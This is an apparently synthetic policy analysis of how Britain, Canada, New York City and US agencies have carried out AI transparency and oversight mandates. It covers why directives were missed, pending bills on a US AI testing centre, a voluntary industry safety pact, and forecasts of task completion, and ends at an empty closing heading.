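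## What happened to AI duties in Britain, Canada and New York City?

Existing offices in Britain, Canada and New York City have taken on AI duties, with different results. British public bodies had published 136 records of their algorithmic tools by August 2026, up from seven in March 2024. Canadian departments must publish an assessment before they automate decisions, but there appears to be no public count of how many have done so. In New York City, the department that enforces a law on AI in hiring received two complaints in two years. It also found only one problem in a group of employers where state auditors found at least 17.

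### Britain's algorithmic transparency records

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a British public body explains how and why it uses an algorithmic tool. The government published the first version in November 2021 and made the records mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The duty also covers bodies that operate at arm's length from ministers, if they serve or deal with the public. A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with people directly. One record describes an algorithm that helps choose which vehicle-testing garages to inspect, and another describes a system that issues energy rebates automatically.

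Each body has to identify its own tools and write the records. A central team supplies the template and advice, but there is no sign that the bodies get separate funding for this work.

Progress was slow at first. In March 2024 the National Audit Office found seven records, and only eight of 32 public bodies said they usually complied, according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*. A year later, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the "slow progress". It had found only 33 records in January 2025 and warned that the government was putting public trust at risk. Officials agreed there should be more records.

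Publication then sped up. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records that May, and a minister's written answer, *Public Sector* (Clark, 2025), reported over 70 in July. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* give later totals.

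| Date | Records published | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | National Audit Office |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| July 2025 | Over 70 | Clark |
| By April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
| By August 2026 | 136, from 73 bodies | Tesseract Academy |

In November 2025 another minister, Murray, gave Parliament a conflicting total of "over 36" (*Public Sector*, 2025). He was probably using an old number.

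The totals also include voluntary records. In the months before May 2025, the central team published 26 records from central departments and their arm's-length bodies, and 10 from local councils and the devolved administrations, for which the standard is recommended but not required.

The government says departments have now caught up. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 they had published a record for every in-scope tool identified by March of that year. This excludes arm's-length bodies and tools identified after March. The claim also assumes that departments found all their tools, which outsiders cannot check. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, told Parliament that no mandated reporting system counts every AI tool in use across central government.

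### Who counted the AI Opportunities Action Plan?

The government also tracked its own progress on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 actions published in January 2025. A year later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) that the government had met 38 of them, or 76 percent. DSIT is responsible for much of the plan, so it was largely assessing its own work. Readers can look up individual actions on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan dashboard* (2026), but the government also runs the dashboard.

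A commitment could count as met before the project was finished. The government had designated five AI Growth Zones, areas where it wants companies to build data centres, but DSIT listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do. The 76 percent is therefore not comparable with the Wilson Center's 7 percent for the US plan, which came from outside government and used a stricter test.

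Much of the British plan also came with money. DSIT cites £2 billion for computing power, up to £500 million to support British AI companies and £240 million for the AI Security Institute. Regulators got far less. DSIT mentions two funds, worth £3.6 million and £8.9 million, that help them build AI skills.

Regulation is also where the plan did worst. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted that the government had met only half of the plan's recommendations on regulation. The unfinished items suggest causes other than the small funds. One unfinished item was to reform the rules on copying text and data to train AI, so that Britain would be at least as competitive as the EU. Lewis Silkin found no work on this and pointed out that the EU's own approach was still changing. Extra staff at a regulator could not settle what copyright policy should be, though they could speed up another unfinished item,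 a scheme to let companies try out AI products that existing rules hinder. The government was still consulting on that scheme.

### Canada's impact assessments

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making gives a duty to an existing official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. Before a department starts using an automated decision system, that official must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must apply. Officials must also keep published assessments up to date, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

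Departments were slow to start. An early article, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cited a newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted. It came from the Treasury Board, which had issued the directive. Departments have published more since, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the assessments concern systems at the immigration department. That may mean that other departments automate few decisions or are not publishing their assessments.

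Even a total would not give a compliance rate, because nobody has published a list of the systems that need an assessment. The closest available list is the federal AI register, which covers 409 systems in 42 institutions. But the register includes early research and trials, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), and these may never be used to make a decision about anyone. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that departments use 86 percent of the listed systems internally, to make their own work more efficient. Some of those systems could still fall under the directive, since an official could use an internal tool to help decide someone's application.

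The government published the register on time, in November 2025, but had set itself an easy target. It had committed to eventually include how each model was trained and how departments look for bias and check quality. The first deadline required only a basic version using existing information, which officials compiled and asked departments to verify, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2025). Das and colleagues found that the entries are mostly technical descriptions, with little about staff training, human judgement or uncertainty. A second version is due by the end of 2026.

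The government enforces the directive internally. The Treasury Board told Research Money that institutions are responsible for publishing their own results. The board can press a department that does not publish, but the directive has no penalty comparable to the daily fines in New York City's law on hiring tools.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post the results and notify candidates. The city gave enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which already handled consumer protection and business licences. The department postponed the start twice while it wrote the rules, and the law took effect in July 2023.

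Few employers have visibly complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found bias audits from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 percent). Groves and colleagues, cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), separately found only 19 published audits in the first six months.

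The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, so these figures do not show that 95 percent of employers broke it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight their managers give the score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. The researchers named this "null compliance".

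Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The law sets no limit on bias, but US regulators and courts often use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which compares the rates at which different groups are selected. A ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and can prompt an investigation. If a company selects 50 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants, for example, the ratio is 0.6. Posting a poor result could therefore help someone sue the employer. Nearly all the audits the students found showed ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results kept them private or decided that the law did not apply to them.

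The fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost up to $547,500 a year. *Null Compliance* points out that a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with a bad audit might sensibly risk the fine, especially if it doubted the city would notice.

### What the city's enforcers missed

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined the city department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had waited for complaints and received only two in that time, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's blog post.

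The shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied. A candidate whose employer posts no notice may never learn that software scored the application. Those who do find out may not reach the right office. Operators misdirected 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

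The department did carry out one review without waiting for complaints. It checked 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. One company could account for several of these. Because all 32 companies had published something, the department's review could not catch any company that had ignored the law altogether.

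The department told the auditors that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that advises employers on bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the audit agrees with theirs on the main findings.

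### Staff, scope or penalties?

| | British records | Canadian assessments | New York City hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Departments and some arm's-length bodies | Federal departments | Employers, with a city department enforcing |
| Staff or money | Existing staff, with help from a central team | An existing senior official for each programme | An existing department, which got more staff and money in 2026 |
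| Latest count | 136 records | No public total | 18 of 391 employers with a posted audit |
| Who counted | An outside organisation | Nobody | University and nonprofit researchers |
| Enforcement | Conditions on new spending | Pressure from the Treasury Board | Fines, rarely used |

Vague scope is most clearly a problem in New York City, where the rules let employers decide whether the law covers them. In Canada it is mainly a problem for outsiders, who cannot tell which of the 409 registered systems need an assessment. Britain published a detailed policy on scope and exemptions in December 2024, and the number of records nearly doubled between January and May 2025. The policy may have helped, but the central team was also working through departments in stages, and Parliament was asking questions.

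Britain and New York also differ in how they use penalties. Britain's duty is a policy, not a law, but a team that asks for money for an in-scope tool must first commit to publishing a record. This gives officials a reason to comply when they need funding, but less reason to publish records for older tools that need no new money. New York's law provides for fines, but the city has seldom taken enforcement action. Hardly anyone was looking for violations, and a larger fine would not have changed that.

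The evidence on staff is mixed. In a survey described in the British committee's report, 70 percent of government bodies said that trouble recruiting and keeping people with AI skills was a barrier to using AI. About half the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. But the number of transparency records roughly quadrupled after January 2025 with little change in the size of the digital workforce. That workforce made up 5.4 percent of the civil service in early 2025 and still about 5 percent in July 2026, according to a letter to the committee from DSIT's top official, Mian (2026). Departments evidently had enough people to write the records once they made the task a priority.

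Staff probably matter more for harder work. The committee's recommendations include estimating the cost of replacing outdated computer systems, and DSIT postponed most of its deadlines for carrying out the recommendations from early 2026 to that autumn or later. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of DSIT's explanation, gives resource allocation as one of the two main reasons for the delay. In Canada, departments had people to fill in the early impact assessments, but not always people with the right expertise. IT departments often wrote the assessments alone, and the World Privacy Forum reports that quality improved when legal and policy specialists joined in.

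New York's department may have been short of staff, as it said, but it also didn't use the free help it had. It reviewed the 32 companies without following its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office, which has the technical expertise the department lacked. Sending callers to the right office also depends more on instructions than on budget.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has a reputation for aggressive enforcement. His priorities include algorithmic decision-making, but also personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and the new investigators may spend most of their time on the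 last three.

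## Is lack of money the cause of missed AI directives?

Lack of money explains only some of the missed AI directives. Under the 2023 US order, agencies wrote plans and named officials with little new funding. In 2026, they missed deadlines on legal questions that more money might not have settled. Money and staff matter more for work that has to continue for years, such as testing models or monitoring an agency's own systems. Even for that work, the Trump administration caused part of the US staff shortage by cutting employees agencies could have kept paying.

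### Six explanations and what each predicts

- Money and staff: funded directives should do better than unfunded ones, and well-staffed agencies better than short-staffed ones with the same task. The gap should be widest for work that never ends.
- White House attention: agencies should deliver while senior officials are checking and slow down when they stop, even if budgets stay the same.
- Clear wording: agencies should do more when a directive names them, describes a product and sets a date.
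- Kind of deliverable: agencies should finish plans and appointments long before services or safeguards, whatever the budget.
- Legal difficulty: delays should cluster where a task stretches an agency's powers or invites a lawsuit, and extra staff should help only a little.
- Change of political aims: work should stop or reverse under new leaders, even where the funding continues.

These explanations overlap. A plan is easy to finish partly because it needs few staff, so a lack of money could also explain why agencies produced many documents but few services. White House attention can also increase staffing, because an agency head who expects the White House to ask about a task will move people onto it.

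| Case | New money | Central tracking | Binding force | Kind of deliverable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directives of 2019 and 2020 | Little known | Weak | Two orders and a law | Documents and open-ended duties | 12 of 45 duties verified |
| US order of 2023 | Little | Strong, with regular White House meetings | Order, then an OMB memo | Mostly documents and appointments | 49 of 69 tasks verified by day 180 |
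| NIST guidance under the 2023 order | None; laboratory funding fell | Strong | Order | Technical documents | Three of five final on time |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Some, mainly for infrastructure and research | White House coordination | Recommendations | Everything from guidance to power lines | 7 of 103 completed, 54 partly |
| US order on state AI laws, 2025 | None known | Deadlines, but no known public tracking | Order | Legal documents | All three March 2026 deadlines missed |
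| US testing centre (CAISI) | $10 million a year and a loan | Growing White House control | Assigned duties and recommendations | Tests, guidance and research | Over 40 evaluations; several tasks with no public result |
| EU standards for the AI Act | Small | Commission deadlines | Formal request to private bodies | Technical standards | One with legal force by October 2026 |
| EU national authorities | Unknown | Notices to the Commission | Law | Naming a public body | 8 of 27 countries by March 2026 |
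| British transparency records | None known | Strong, by a central team | Mandatory policy | Short documents | From 7 to 136 in about 29 months |
| British AI Opportunities Action Plan | Large for computing, small for regulators | Public dashboard | The government's own plan | Mixed | 38 of 50 actions, by its own count |
| Canadian impact assessments | None known | Weak | Mandatory directive | Questionnaires | No public total |
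| New York City hiring law | None known until 2026 | Weak; the city waited for complaints | Law with fines | Audits by employers | 18 of 391 employers with a posted audit |

Central tracking is the explanation that best fits these results. Public bodies did well under the 2023 order and the British transparency standard, where a central office supplied templates and followed progress. They did badly under the 2019 order, when nobody told agencies whether they were covered. Legal force fits the results poorly, since New York's law carries daily fines and the British standard is only a policy. EU countries were slow to name regulators, so appointments are not always easy.

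Twelve cases are too few to distinguish between six explanations, and they are a particularly poor test of the effect of money because nearly all the directives came with so little. The British action plan had the most money, but the government assessed its own performance.

### Why did the 2023 order do better than the earlier ones?

The strongest evidence against lack of money as the cause comes from comparing the directives of 2019 and 2020 with the order of 2023. None of them brought agencies much new money, yet Stanford researchers could verify that only 27 percent of the earlier duties had been carried out, compared with 71 percent of the tasks due in the first 180 days of the 2023 order.

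The earlier count included open-ended duties, which are harder to verify. Without them, the share the researchers could verify is still 27 percent (7 of the 26 earlier duties with deadlines). By then, agencies had also had about two years or longer to carry out the earlier directives.

Better publicity may account for some of the gap. Lawrence and colleagues coded 12 of those 26 duties as unknown. If agencies had quietly finished all 12, the earlier share would be 73 percent, slightly above the later one. But GAO found that two of the tasks they had coded as unknown were unfinished, and agencies had probably done some of the 20 tasks that researchers could not confirm under the 2023 order, which would raise the later share.

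Agencies therefore almost certainly did better in 2023 and 2024, and new money cannot be the reason. More White House attention and clearer instructions are more likely reasons, but they came at the same time, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

Staff may still have mattered to how agencies carried out the 2023 order. By late 2023, every large agency that GAO audited already had an official responsible for AI, and most had compiled an inventory. Agencies could build on that work, and officials already on the payroll did much of the rest. Nobody has measured what those officials stopped doing to make time for it.

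### Did the 2023 success go beyond documents and appointments?

Most of the 13 requirements that GAO (2024) found complete involved councils, guidance or lists of priorities, but the research computing pilot was a working service that kept growing. The hiring drive also added capacity, until the next administration's staff cuts undid much of it.

Safeguards made the least visible progress in the 2024 compliance plans and the 2025 inventories. A staff shortage could explain this, but so could a White House that checked whether plans existed but not whether anyone followed them.

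The American and British testing centres offer stronger evidence that money matters. In safety documents for their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited findings to the British institute, which is far better funded, but none to CAISI, the American centre. The British institute also has more influence within its government than CAISI has, so money may not be the whole reason. Still, a centre as small as CAISI cannot test every important model in depth, even if the White House follows its work closely.

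### What has research outside AI found?

US agencies also miss deadlines in other fields, so the early AI results were not unusual. Most of the research concerns rulemaking, in which agencies write binding regulations. R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015) reported that agencies had met fewer than half of Congress's rulemaking deadlines over about two decades. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) cites a GAO finding that the Environmental Protection Agency was late with 256 (76 percent) of the 338 actions required under the Clean Air Act.

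Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in administrative law*, found that agencies generally moved faster when they had a deadline, but that the effect was modest. Agencies with a deadline were also more likely to issue "interim final" rules, which take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. In the study's data, which Wu quotes, agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days for significant rules.

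Enforcement seems to help more than money. According to the R Street Institute, agencies met almost 80 percent of the deadlines that courts set, and the outside groups that had sued often monitored progress. A court order brings no money, so agencies can apparently find the capacity when someone enforces the deadline. Part of the difference may be timing, because a court usually sets a deadline after an agency has missed an earlier one and has had longer to work.

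*A Race for the Regs* argues that deadlines in laws should spur agencies more when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. The AI record gives this little support. Agencies did well under the 2023 order, when the parties shared power, and missed the March 2026 deadlines, when Republicans controlled both branches. However, those deadlines came from presidential orders, not laws.

Two large studies find that staffing matters as well. *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) examined more than 22,000 agency regulations reviewed by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of OMB. Reviews took longer when the office was understaffed and overloaded. The shortage also made it harder for the president to speed up priority rules.

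This matters for AI because OMB's late memos delayed other agencies under the 2019 order and the AI in Government Act, though nobody has shown that understaffing made the memos late. It also complicates the case for central tracking, which needs its own staff. *Beyond Structure and Process*, a history of the same office, attributes the office's effectiveness less to President Reagan's 1981 order than to a decade of experiments and continued investment in staff, influence and reputation.

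In *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, Bednar (2025) tracked 5,161 rulemakings that 152 agencies began during the first terms of George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Agencies finished 64 percent of them by the end of the term. Bednar scored each agency's capacity by the size, expertise and experience of its policymaking staff before the president took office, so the new administration could not have affected the scores. He then estimated how long rulemakings took using a survival model, a statistical method that accounts for those still unfinished when the data end.

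Bednar found that agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish their rules, whether the president had much or little control over them, and even after accounting for the president's priorities. If the same holds for AI, White House attention works only where an agency has people who can respond to it. That would fit the results of the 2023 order, which were best at large agencies.

However, Bednar measured staff, not budgets, and he argues that building capacity does not always require more spending. Writing a regulation also takes more expertise than naming an official or filling in a template, so his findings are a better guide to standards, technical guidance and safeguards than to the simpler AI tasks.

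Research on executive orders supports the idea that clear instructions matter. *Executive orders are not always effective* (Kennedy, 2014) studied orders from 1989 to 2011 and counted an agency as responding only if it issued a final rule that cited the order.

| What the order did | Approximate chance of a response |
|---|---|
| Average order | 2.5% |
| Named the agency | 8.5% |
| Asked for a formal rule | 35% |
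| Named the agency and asked for a formal rule | Over 67% |

Many orders, such as those that only set up an advisory committee, don't need a rule, so the 2.5 percent figure doesn't measure disobedience. Orders that ask for a rule will also naturally lead to more rules than orders that don't. The effect of naming the agency is more useful here, because many agencies were unsure whether the early AI directives applied to them.

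Kennedy also found that agencies responded less often when their heads were ideologically further from the president and when they had a larger share of political appointees. He suggests that agencies with many appointees may be less competently managed, but he did not test this. In *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025) looked at 103 orders from 1988 to 2004 and found that agencies were more likely to respond when the instructions were specific and when they had the capacity to comply. Agencies with more independence from the president responded less when the White House had drafted the order without them.

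### What do the counts miss?

If outsiders find no public evidence that an agency completed a task, they cannot tell whether it did. For this reason, the status of about a third of the AI Action Plan is unknown in the Wilson Center's audit. Counts based on public evidence therefore favour governments that publicise their work.

Governments that assess themselves tend to overstate their compliance, as with the White House's claim that agencies met every deadline in the 2023 order. Officials' statements about resources are also hard to interpret, because an agency may cite a shortage as an excuse, as may have happened in New York, or hide one out of embarrassment.

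Drafts also make it harder to count what agencies have finished. The Wilson Center reasonably treats NIST's draft on data centre security as a partial output. Counting drafts as finished would make NIST's recent record look much better than it is. Finished work can also be poor. Agencies in Trump's first term completed 68 percent of their new rules, more than under Bush or Obama, but Bednar notes that they had a low success rate when people challenged the administration's rules in court.

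The choice of requirements can change a result even more. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) reported that three agencies had completed 49 of 55 leadership and oversight requirements in President Biden's cybersecurity order. But the order had 115 provisions, and a GAO official told Federal News Network that the auditors had chosen the 55 they considered most foundational. The completion rate for the whole order could be anywhere from 43 percent, if agencies finished none of the other 60, to 95 percent, if they finished them all. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the success of the 2023 AI order was more than a fluke.

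The AI cases are not a random sample either, because researchers and auditors tend to study prominent directives, which probably get more attention from officials than obscure ones. Being studied can also change how agencies behave. Lawrence and colleagues warn that if agencies start treating the tracked measures as goals, the measures will no longer show whether the agencies are prepared for AI.

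### Is it useful for agencies to leave some work undone?

Some of the missing work may not have been worth doing. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, a study of rules with statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2012, treats compliance as a management problem in which agencies must fit their tasks to what is politically feasible and what their staff can handle. When resources are scarce, managers have to rank those tasks. If every directive came with money, presidents and legislators would have less reason to ask whether they needed each one. Scott Atherley, who wrote the R Street study, thinks legislators probably make many duplicative, unclear or needlessly complex requests.

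Two earlier cases fit this view. The government's personnel office put off creating a single job classification for AI, and NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported software flaw. Both agencies may have used their staff better than if they had done everything expected of them.

Agencies short of money or staff do not always make good choices, though. Gersen and O'Connell point out that deadlines move resources away from work without deadlines. Wu adds that penalties for lateness are suitable when an agency has enough resources, or when Congress is willing to let the agency's other work suffer. A short-staffed agency will tend to finish the plan that the White House is waiting for and put off checking a system that affects the public, because outsiders notice a missing plan sooner than a missed check. NIST at least announced which flaws it would stop analysing, so security teams could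 look elsewhere for that analysis.

### Do presidents issue some orders as signals?

Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues in his book *False Front* that presidents often issue orders to claim credit, knowing that the orders will achieve little. Lowande told Grossmann (2024), in *Will Trump have unilateral power or just pretend he does?*, that about one in four domestic policy orders does not directly change what the government does. He also said that orders are most likely to lack resources when the opposing party controls part of Congress. If the purpose of an order is to show supporters where the president stands, a lack of funding does not make it a failure, and counting its missing deliverables does not measure whether it succeeded.

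An order may also persuade people outside the federal government. In the Ford School's *Civic courage in an age of executive action*, Lowande argues that a president who had to enforce every order would soon run out of capacity, so presidents hope people will obey without being forced. The December 2025 order on state AI laws may have worked partly this way. Colorado weakened its AI law before any court had ruled on the law's validity, but the state was also facing a lawsuit. Other states kept regulating.

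Lowande identifies empty orders by their text. His example is Trump's order creating the 1776 Commission, which contained a lot of rhetoric, cited no statute and gave the commission little to do. The December order, by contrast, named agencies, products and dates, which suggests that the White House wanted the documents as well as the publicity. Without a test based on the text, officials could respond to any missed deadline by saying the order was only meant as a signal. Even Lowande says he could not tell policymakers what share of executive actions the government carries out.

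## What does the record predict for new oversight mandates?

If Congress writes the US testing centre into law on the terms now before the House, the centre will probably set itself up on time and publish much of its guidance as drafts. Some of its continuing duties will probably produce nothing the public can see. The September 2026 safety pact has worse prospects because the White House has not said how it will check whether companies comply.

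### The bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has advanced the furthest. It would keep the centre inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its latest known step was the House science committee's unanimous approval on 25 June, reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

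Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516) on 27 April 2026. It covers many subjects, from whistleblowers to school lessons, so it went to seven committees. Obernolte and Lori Trahan then released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

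| | AI Security and Innovation Act | American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known status | Approved by committee, 25 June | Introduced 27 April | Discussion draft, 4 June |
| The centre's main tasks | Test American and foreign models, write guidance, check whether developers use it | Research how to test AI, support standards, run a consortium | 27 duties, including licensing private auditors |
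| Money authorized | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $10 million, 2027 only | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Special hiring power | Up to 15 experts | Extends NIST's existing power from five years to seven | No limit on numbers |
| Centre "subject to the availability of appropriations"? | No | Yes | No |
| Centre's legal basis expires | After 5 years | After 6 years | After 3 years |

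None of these authorizations provides any money. The clause in the table's fifth row determines what the Commerce Department must do if the money never comes. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the department would still have to do the work Congress assigned. Under H.R. 8516, it would not have to set up the centre, and the centre's listed activities would be optional because the bill says it "may" carry them out. H.R. 8516 would also put NIST's director, or someone the director picks, in charge of the centre, which would make the current stopgap the normal arrangement.

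All three will very probably have to start again, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bills it has not passed will expire then, unless their sponsors can attach them to a larger law in the remaining weeks. In July, Obernolte also introduced part of the discussion draft as a stand-alone bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require audits and incident reports from frontier developers, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). It faces the same deadline.

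Meanwhile, legislators keep proposing new work for NIST. On the day the science committee approved the centre's bill, it also approved five others that would give the agency tasks on federal data for training AI, documentation of AI models, the origins of digital content, tracking AI flaws, and the energy and water that data centres use. In October, members of both parties proposed that NIST also write guidance on distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers to copy its abilities (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

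Funding is further behind. Six weeks into fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had not marked up its 12 November draft of the Commerce Department's spending bill for that year.

### What will the safety pact produce?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to test them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to computer systems.

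Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would soon name an overseer and a committee of about 10 people. Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early November, the Associated Press report on ABC News found that the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies. The White House cited the new force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

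New York City's hiring law is the closest precedent because it also relies on private auditors whom the companies choose. That law at least requires employers to post the results or face fines, yet most posted nothing. The pact has neither a posting requirement nor fines, as far as anyone has reported. In its favour, it covers only six companies, all closely watched, and Rugaber and colleagues note that some had already taken or promised some of these steps.

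By the end of September 2027, at least four of the six companies will probably have named both an auditor and a board committee (65 percent confidence). The government is very unlikely to have published an assessment of all six companies' compliance by then (10 percent). Such an assessment would be good evidence that a voluntary promise can work without a law or a budget if the White House keeps asking about it.

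### A forecast for one bill, task by task

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the best bill to test because it has advanced furthest and sets clear tasks. The forecast below assumes that Congress passes the June 2026 text and gives the centre between $10 million and $20 million a year. All periods except the annual report's run from the day the bill becomes law. The percentages are judgements based on the past cases, not the output of a model.

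| Task | Deadline | Forecast | Confidence | Past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the centre | 60 days | On time | 95% | GSA already had the AI centre that a 2020 law required |
| Appoint a director | 3 months | On time, if an official with another job counts | 80% | All 24 major agencies named a Chief AI Officer on time in 2024 |
| Define "covered frontier system", the models the centre is to test | 180 days | Draft on time, final version late | 65% | The centre's 2024 guidance on misuse |
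| Set up a process for voluntary testing agreements | None | In place within a year | 90% | Agreements with five developers |
| Assess foreign models | None | At least two public reports within a year | 85% | Reports on DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi |
| Assess American models | None | Tests continue, but no public assessment within a year | 75% | None on NIST's list since late 2024 |
| Publish standards and guidelines | None | More drafts than final texts after 18 months | 70% | NIST's AI guidance since 2025 |
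| Evaluate and improve defences against seven named threats | None | Nothing public on at least two of them after 18 months | 70% | No separate report on backdoors |
| Assess whether developers follow the guidelines | None | Nothing public after 18 months | 75% | Half of agencies lacked a full plan for maintaining their AI inventories |
| Report to Congress each year | 90 days after the president's budget | First report due after enactment is late | 60% | OPM's plan for AI jobs was seven months late |

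Confidence in the forecast for the director would be much lower if the post had to be full-time. The bill requires someone with suitable experience but does not forbid that person from holding another job, so the Commerce Department could comply by keeping NIST's director in charge. The estimated chance of a full-time director within three months is 45 percent, because the post has been vacant since July.

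The bill uses the term "covered frontier system" to specify which models developers can submit for voluntary tests and which guidelines the centre should help write. A late definition could therefore delay other tasks, as OMB's late memo did under the 2019 order. Any delay should do less damage this time because the centre already tests models without a legal definition. The definition is also hard to write well. One based on computing power would be easy to apply but could soon be out of date, while one based on abilities would require the centre to measure a model before knowing whether the bill covered it.

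More money would do little to increase public reporting on American models, because the bill lets the director decide whether to publish an assessment and bars the centre from releasing information that a developer provided unless the developer agrees. A company with a poor result would have good reason to refuse. Confidentiality may still be justified, because companies are unlikely to volunteer unreleased models without it.

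Checking whether developers follow the guidelines is the duty most likely to lapse. It has no deadline, it requires the centre to question companies it needs as partners, and it can start only after the guidelines exist. Work on some of the threats may also lapse. The bill names seven: tampering with models, data leaks, hidden instructions that hijack a model, theft of a model through its answers, jailbreaks, attacks through suppliers, and malicious code in saved model files. A team of a few dozen people could write something on all of them, but it would probably prioritize the newest models.

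The bill requires the first annual report, for fiscal 2027, within 90 days of the president's budget for that year. Trump sent Congress that budget in the first half of 2026, so the report would already be overdue on the day the bill became law. The other two proposals contain the same provision. The forecast is therefore for the first report due after enactment.

If the confidence levels are right, two or three of the ten forecasts should be wrong. Five or more wrong forecasts would mean that the record was a poor guide, although a single event, such as the White House closing the centre, could make several wrong at once. The most informative failure would occur if the centre, with $20 million or less, finalised the definition on time and published work on all seven threats and on developers' compliance within 18 months. That would suggest a small centre can sustain ongoing work if the law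 describes it clearly. If Congress instead provided $100 million and the same duties still lapsed, a shortage of money could hardly be the main obstacle.

The Great American AI Act would be much harder to carry out. The centre would have to license and discipline private auditors and, within 180 days, open a confidential channel for reports of serious incidents. Its director would have to review every report that a frontier developer sent, and the centre could not put off these reviews the way it can leave guidance in draft. The list of 27 duties also includes tasks that have little to do with model testing, such as listing priority occupations for AI training and examining how the government could use AI against fraud.

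### Would guaranteed money help?

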